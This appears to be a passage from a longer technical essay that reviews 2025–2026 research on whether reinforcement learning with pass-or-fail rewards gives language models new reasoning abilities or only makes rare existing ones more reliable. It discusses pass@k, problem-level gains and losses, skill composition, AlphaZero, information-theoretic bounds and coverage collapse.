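Selection can explain an improvement only if the base model already succeeds now and then. Researchers test this by giving the base model and the trained model the same large number of attempts at each problem. The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p,

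pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.1% and its pass@1,000 is about 63%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Which of two models scores higher can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt, while a trained model has a 90% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model would solve about 45% of the problems and the base model about 2%. With 256 attempts, the base model would solve about 99% and the trained model about 50%.

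### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this reversal in almost every comparison they made. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on six mathematics tests, and ran similar comparisons on coding and on problems with pictures. The trained models were ahead when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test that includes many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points with 128 attempts.

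Yue and colleagues tracked one run step by step and found that pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the problems a trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those its base model could solve. They concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored higher than its base model at every k.

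They also checked how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found them as probable per token as the base model's more typical solutions. But they checked only two problems, with 16 solutions each, and a per-token average can hide a few improbable choices at the points that decide an answer.

### Lucky guesses and abilities in name only

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. At large k, a model can get credit by guessing for a problem it can't solve.

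Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six such problems, excluding an ambiguous case, and the trained model had one for four of six. They found the same reversal in coding, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests, so guessing can't explain the whole effect.

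Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored the reasoning on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. Another language model judged the reasoning in each solution several times. By this measure, a trained Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was much less clear on two easier tests, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

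This weakens the claim that base models can already do everything their trained versions can, at least on hard problems with guessable answers. The judge is a weak point, since a model trained on long, explicit solutions may rate that style more highly. Wen and colleagues' own theory also describes selection. They assume that sound reasoning leads to a right answer more often than unsound reasoning, and prove that GRPO then makes sound reasoning more common. The proof requires that the model already produce some sound reasoning before training.

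The comparison also depends on how the researchers prompt the base model. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) studies a model that can answer with or without a "thinking" mode. One check gave the model 192 attempts at each of 50 hard problems and scored both its answers and its reasoning. Without thinking, the untrained model solved 5 problems and the trained model solved 26. This gap is weak evidence of a new ability, because the untrained model solved 25 with thinking. The trained model solved 30 with thinking, a lead too small to rule out chance.

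Even when the reasoning is sound, a success at very large k can also be weak evidence that the base model already had a usable ability. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large k, drawing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Suppose a base model solves a problem with probability 10⁻⁹. Its pass@1,000 is one in a million, and even R1-Zero's 5.3 million training attempts would have had only a 0.5% chance of including a success. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, reaching the first success would take about ten trillion tokens on average, as much text as is used to pretrain some models. Training that made such a solution common would count as building a new ability, because the base model almost never produces it.

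### Problems gained and problems lost

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@k falls, if it loses more problems than it gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable.

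They blame the losses on continuing to train on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

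When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Standard GRPO would not update the model on such problems, but their version scored every failure −1, which made the failed attempts less likely. This update contains no correct solutions and mostly moves probability to other things the model might have written, which is closer to searching among rare modes than to building a new one.

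An untrained model can also fail 256 times in a row on a problem it occasionally solves. If its success rate is 1 in 1,000, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and another 256 attempts would then include a success 23% of the time. Chen and colleagues also analyzed sampling noise and conclude that the gains are real. But if training raised the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, pass@256 would rise from 23% to 92%, and the new behavior would have had a novelty of only ten bits.

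A similar problem affects *KARL* (2026), which reports that reinforcement learning took search agents beyond what their base model knew. After three rounds of training, one attempt by the trained model scored as well as the best of eight by the base model, and the best of two beat the best of sixteen. These two results are likely to occur together. For example, if the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, it succeeds at least once in 34% of sets of eight attempts and 56% of sets of sixteen. A trained model that succeeds 34% of the time would reach 56% in two attempts. Selection alone could raise the success rate from 5% to 34%.

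The best-known attempt to achieve more through much longer training is ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL kept expanding what its model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, but plateaued on others. This fits the idea that reward can add more where pretraining supplied less.

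A broader test, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, October 2026), found little expansion in the problems models could solve. It compared 20 released models, including a later version of ProRL, with the models they started from. Yang divided each gain in accuracy into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting problems that only the starting model solved, Yang found that the third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

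Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and the difference remained for only five. With 56 more attempts, the starting models solved 87 of the first 121. In other cases, the difference disappeared when he generated new answers, or it was only in the form of the answer. The later ProRL model accounted for two of the five, but across the 16 models with known training lengths, models trained for longer were barely more likely to solve additional problems.

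Token limits explained much of the rest. On the problems where training had helped most at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. When Yang raised the starting models' limit to about 64,000 tokens, they scored 80%.

These results may understate what reward can do for a base model. Nearly all the starting models had already learned long reasoning from stronger models or earlier training, which left less for reinforcement learning to discover. Yang's measure also excludes problems that the starting model never solved if it ran out of tokens on some attempts. Counting those problems as unsolved would raise the later ProRL model's net gain on new physics problems to 6.7 points. Results can also differ when reinforcement learning starts earlier. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it directly to unfinished base models and raised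 both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school mathematics.

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, released in November, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offered an explanation for the conflicting results. They began with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, pretrained on data in which the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. Rewarding correct answers on the common digits reduced pass@k. Rewarding correct answers on the rare digits raised pass@k at first, but it later fell as the network forgot the common digits. A network with random starting weights showed no such decline.

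They found a similar pattern in language models. When easy and hard problems were mixed together, the model improved mostly on the easy ones. Training on hard problems did more to expand what the model could solve, but long training on them made it worse at the easy ones. On an unfamiliar kind of task, the model has little to forget, so the gains show up in pass@k. In mathematics, losses on problems the model could already solve can hide these gains.

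As of late 2026, the studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. After ordinary reward training, a model gives right answers much more reliably. It stops solving some problems that the base model solved only rarely, and starts solving a smaller number of others. Whether those gains count as new abilities depends partly on how many answers researchers sample from the base model for each problem. A behavior with a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 would usually look new if they sampled 16 answers, but not if they sampled 10,000. Few of these studies can distinguish a rare ability from an absent one.

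### Putting known skills together

Experiments on composition come closer to showing that reward can build a new ability, because researchers can teach a model the parts and then check whether reward teaches it to combine them. If a model knows 24 functions that each change a piece of text, such as reversing it or repeating it, there are 576 ways to apply two of them in order and nearly eight million ways to apply five. A model that learns a general way to feed one function's result into the next can handle all of these, even though researchers could show it only a small fraction of them.

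Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward could teach this habit to a model that already knew the individual functions. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused their 24 functions and found that reinforcement learning, applied after fine-tuning on worked examples, substantially improved accuracy on combinations that appeared in neither training stage.

*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that the habit of linking steps has to exist before reinforcement learning can strengthen it. Its models learned to solve single problems, and some also saw problems with two linked parts. All the models were then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The models that had seen two-part problems improved substantially, while the others didn't improve, even though they had the individual skills. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues'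 result. One possible reason is that models differ in how often they try to link steps before any reward arrives, and a model that never tries can't be rewarded for it.

Large gains on longer problems can also come from making each part more reliable. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems made by joining two ordinary ones, then tested the models on problems made from three. A four-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after training on ordinary problems. If the parts succeed or fail independently, raising the success rate on each part from 74% to 89% would produce that difference. A better ability to link parts could produce it too, and the total score isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

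*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the structure of solutions in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution's shape is the way its operations are grouped. For example, (a + b) × (c − d) combines the results of two separate operations, while in a − (b ÷ (c + d)) each operation after the first uses the result of the one before it, with the nesting on the right. After reinforcement learning, models could use more numbers than they had trained on and produce shapes they hadn't practiced. They learned shallow, balanced shapes first and remained weak on shapes with deep nesting on the right.

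This is better evidence of reuse than a higher score alone, but it has limits. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and often raised accuracy on each to above 69%. The training made no difference on problems that combined finding greatest common divisors with finding the roots of polynomials. Accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that required a different strategy from the one in training. Reward can extend an existing way of combining skills, but so far it has been much less reliable at producing a new one.

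### Learning a game from its rules

Little information does not imply little novelty, because a computer can turn a few bits into behavior that nobody foresaw, given enough computation. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, is the classic example. It learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, starting with random network weights, and became stronger than the best existing programs.

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, using its network to explore possible continuations before each move. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the search's choices and the game's winner, and the improved network made the next search better. Chess training took about 44 million games. A win, draw or loss carries at most 1.6 bits, so the results of all those games came to at most 70 million bits, or about nine megabytes.

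Even those bits carried no information from outside the program, because the rules determine who has won and the program chose all the moves itself. Anyone with the rules, the training code and the random seed could in principle rerun the training and get the same network. Yet the network played in ways that surprised grandmasters, who went on to study its games.

"Novel" can mean at least three things here. A behavior can be improbable under the starting model, it can take many bits to describe, or it can be unknown to people. AlphaZero's chess was novel in the first and last senses but not in the middle one:

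| | Improbable under the starting model | Long to describe | Unknown to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's chess | Extremely | No, given the rules and the training code | In part |
| A random 128-bit password | Extremely | Yes, 128 bits | No, whoever set it knows it |
| Always answering in French | Slightly, 10 bits | No | No |

A random network choosing among 30 legal moves at each turn would reproduce a particular series of 40 good moves about once in 2¹⁹⁶ attempts. But a short description is enough to specify how to find such moves, because they follow from the rules.

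The information bound limits only how many bits it takes to specify the trained model. B pass-or-fail grades can lead to at most 2ᴮ final models, so someone who can rerun the training needs at most B bits to identify the one that resulted. The bound still allows results that were very improbable under the base model or that no one had thought of before.

The bound therefore strictly limits how many arbitrary facts a model can learn from reward, but it is looser on what the model can work out from information it already has. No amount of thinking will reveal a random password. A good chess move or a mathematical proof does follow from what the system already has, and the difficulty is in finding it. A few bits of reward might therefore guide a model to a method that no one has used, even though they can't teach it a stranger's phone number.

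Ordinary reinforcement learning on language models lacks two things that made this work for AlphaZero. First, AlphaZero's opponent improved at the same rate as it did, so the results of games stayed hard to predict and therefore informative, whereas a fixed set of problems becomes too easy or remains too hard. Second, AlphaZero searched ahead at every move and learned from the results of that search, while GRPO learns only from complete attempts that the model happens to write. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but credits the whole system, including search, interaction with an environment and new information.

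### How bits and rounds add up

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, but a training run collects many of them. A run with 500,000 such rewards can receive up to 500,000 bits, or about 62 kilobytes, which is the size of a 10,000-word essay in plain text. That is too small to hold an encyclopedia, but more than a hundred times the size of the program that raised a base model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from below 30% to 72%.

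*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a real run of about this size. The run trained the four-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-4B for 460 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each, or 471,040 rewards in total. Accuracy in training rose from 7% at the first step to 41% at step 50, and leveled off at 50% to 54% after about 150 steps. The first 50 steps produced about four fifths of the final gain from at most 6.4 kilobytes of reward. More than two thirds of the rewards came after the model had stopped improving, so the maximum information that all the rewards could carry is a poor measure of how much the model learned.

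The order in which the bits arrive can matter more than their number. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion settings, so identifying the right one takes about 33 bits. If the lock gives no sign until all ten dials are right, finding the setting takes five billion tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, someone can find the setting one dial at a time, in at most 100 tries.

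Reinforcement learning can do something similar because every update changes the model that generates the next attempts. A base model would combine the three habits described earlier only about once in a billion attempts. But if some problems need only the first habit, others need two, and the hardest need all three, rewards on the easiest problems can make the first habit common, which makes the second easier to find. At each stage, the next habit has odds of 1 in 1,000, so the whole sequence might take thousands or tens of thousands of attempts instead of billions.

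Each step toward a new ability must itself be rewarded. If every problem requires all three habits, the first one brings no reward on its own and may become rarer. The model must also use each habit often enough for training to strengthen it, which the count of successful groups measures in the key-and-hammer games. The two-part problems in *Select and Improve* may have provided a rewarded intermediate step. In Yang's own training run, which lacked such a step, repeated practice on 60 hard physics problems raised the success rate on them from 10% to 28% but didn't change it on 293 other hard problems.

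An ability built in rounds is still subject to the limit on description length, because every useful choice along the way requires bits. But that limit is high, and the habits can come from the model's own attempts.

### When training removes its own alternatives

Later rounds can select only from what earlier rounds leave. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, published in November, show that training can make the best response rarer even while the average reward rises. They call this coverage collapse. Their measure of coverage is

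C = the average over prompts of 1 / P(best response),

which is the average number of attempts needed to see a best response. A larger C is therefore worse.

A small example shows how the best response can lose ground. The simplest policy gradient changes the log weight of each response at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model has three possible responses and an average reward of 0.57:

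| Response | Reward | Probability | Reward minus average | Push on its log weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 5% | +0.43 | +0.022 |
| Decent | 0.8 | 65% | +0.23 | +0.150 |
| Useless | 0 | 30% | −0.57 | −0.171 |

The decent response gets seven times as much push as the best one because the model writes it more often, so its share grows and the best response's share shrinks. Once the decent response dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8. The push on the best response is then only 0.2 times its small probability, so its share recovers slowly.

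Huang and colleagues prove that this can become extreme. In their example, the base model needs at most six attempts on average to give the best response. During training with REINFORCE, that number grows exponentially with 1/√ε, where ε is how far the final model's reward may fall below the maximum. Dividing ε by four doubles the exponent. The model eventually recovers, but recovery takes longer the larger the number of attempts becomes. The result doesn't depend on sampling noise, because the proof uses exact averages over all possible responses.

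The example requires a reward with a grade between pass and fail. With one prompt and a plain pass-or-fail reward, the average reward is the probability of a right answer, so the average can't rise while that probability falls. Partial credit, such as R1-Zero's separate reward for correct tags, can supply the middle grade. Real networks also share parameters between problems, so an update that helps with one problem can hurt another. The losses that Chen and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues measured probably come from this sharing, which the theorem's example leaves out.

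The theorem still holds with a KL penalty that ties the model to its base model, so the penalty doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak enough to let the model reach a high reward, and a penalty that weak pulls the model back strongly only after the best response has become extremely rare. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' results, in which adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

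As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose moving the reference point. Training uses a strong penalty, so the model changes only a little and keeps its alternatives. The current model then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. Many small changes can add up to a large one, as in the example of the three habits. ProRL and DeepSeek's methods already included such resets, which may help explain why long runs can keep improving.

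For a simplified model in which only the last layer learns, Huang and colleagues prove that training with resets reaches a nearly optimal result, in a number of attempts and updates that depends on the base model's coverage. The guarantee is useful when the best response appears once in six attempts, or once in 1,000. At one in a billion, it allows for so many attempts and updates that no one could run them all.
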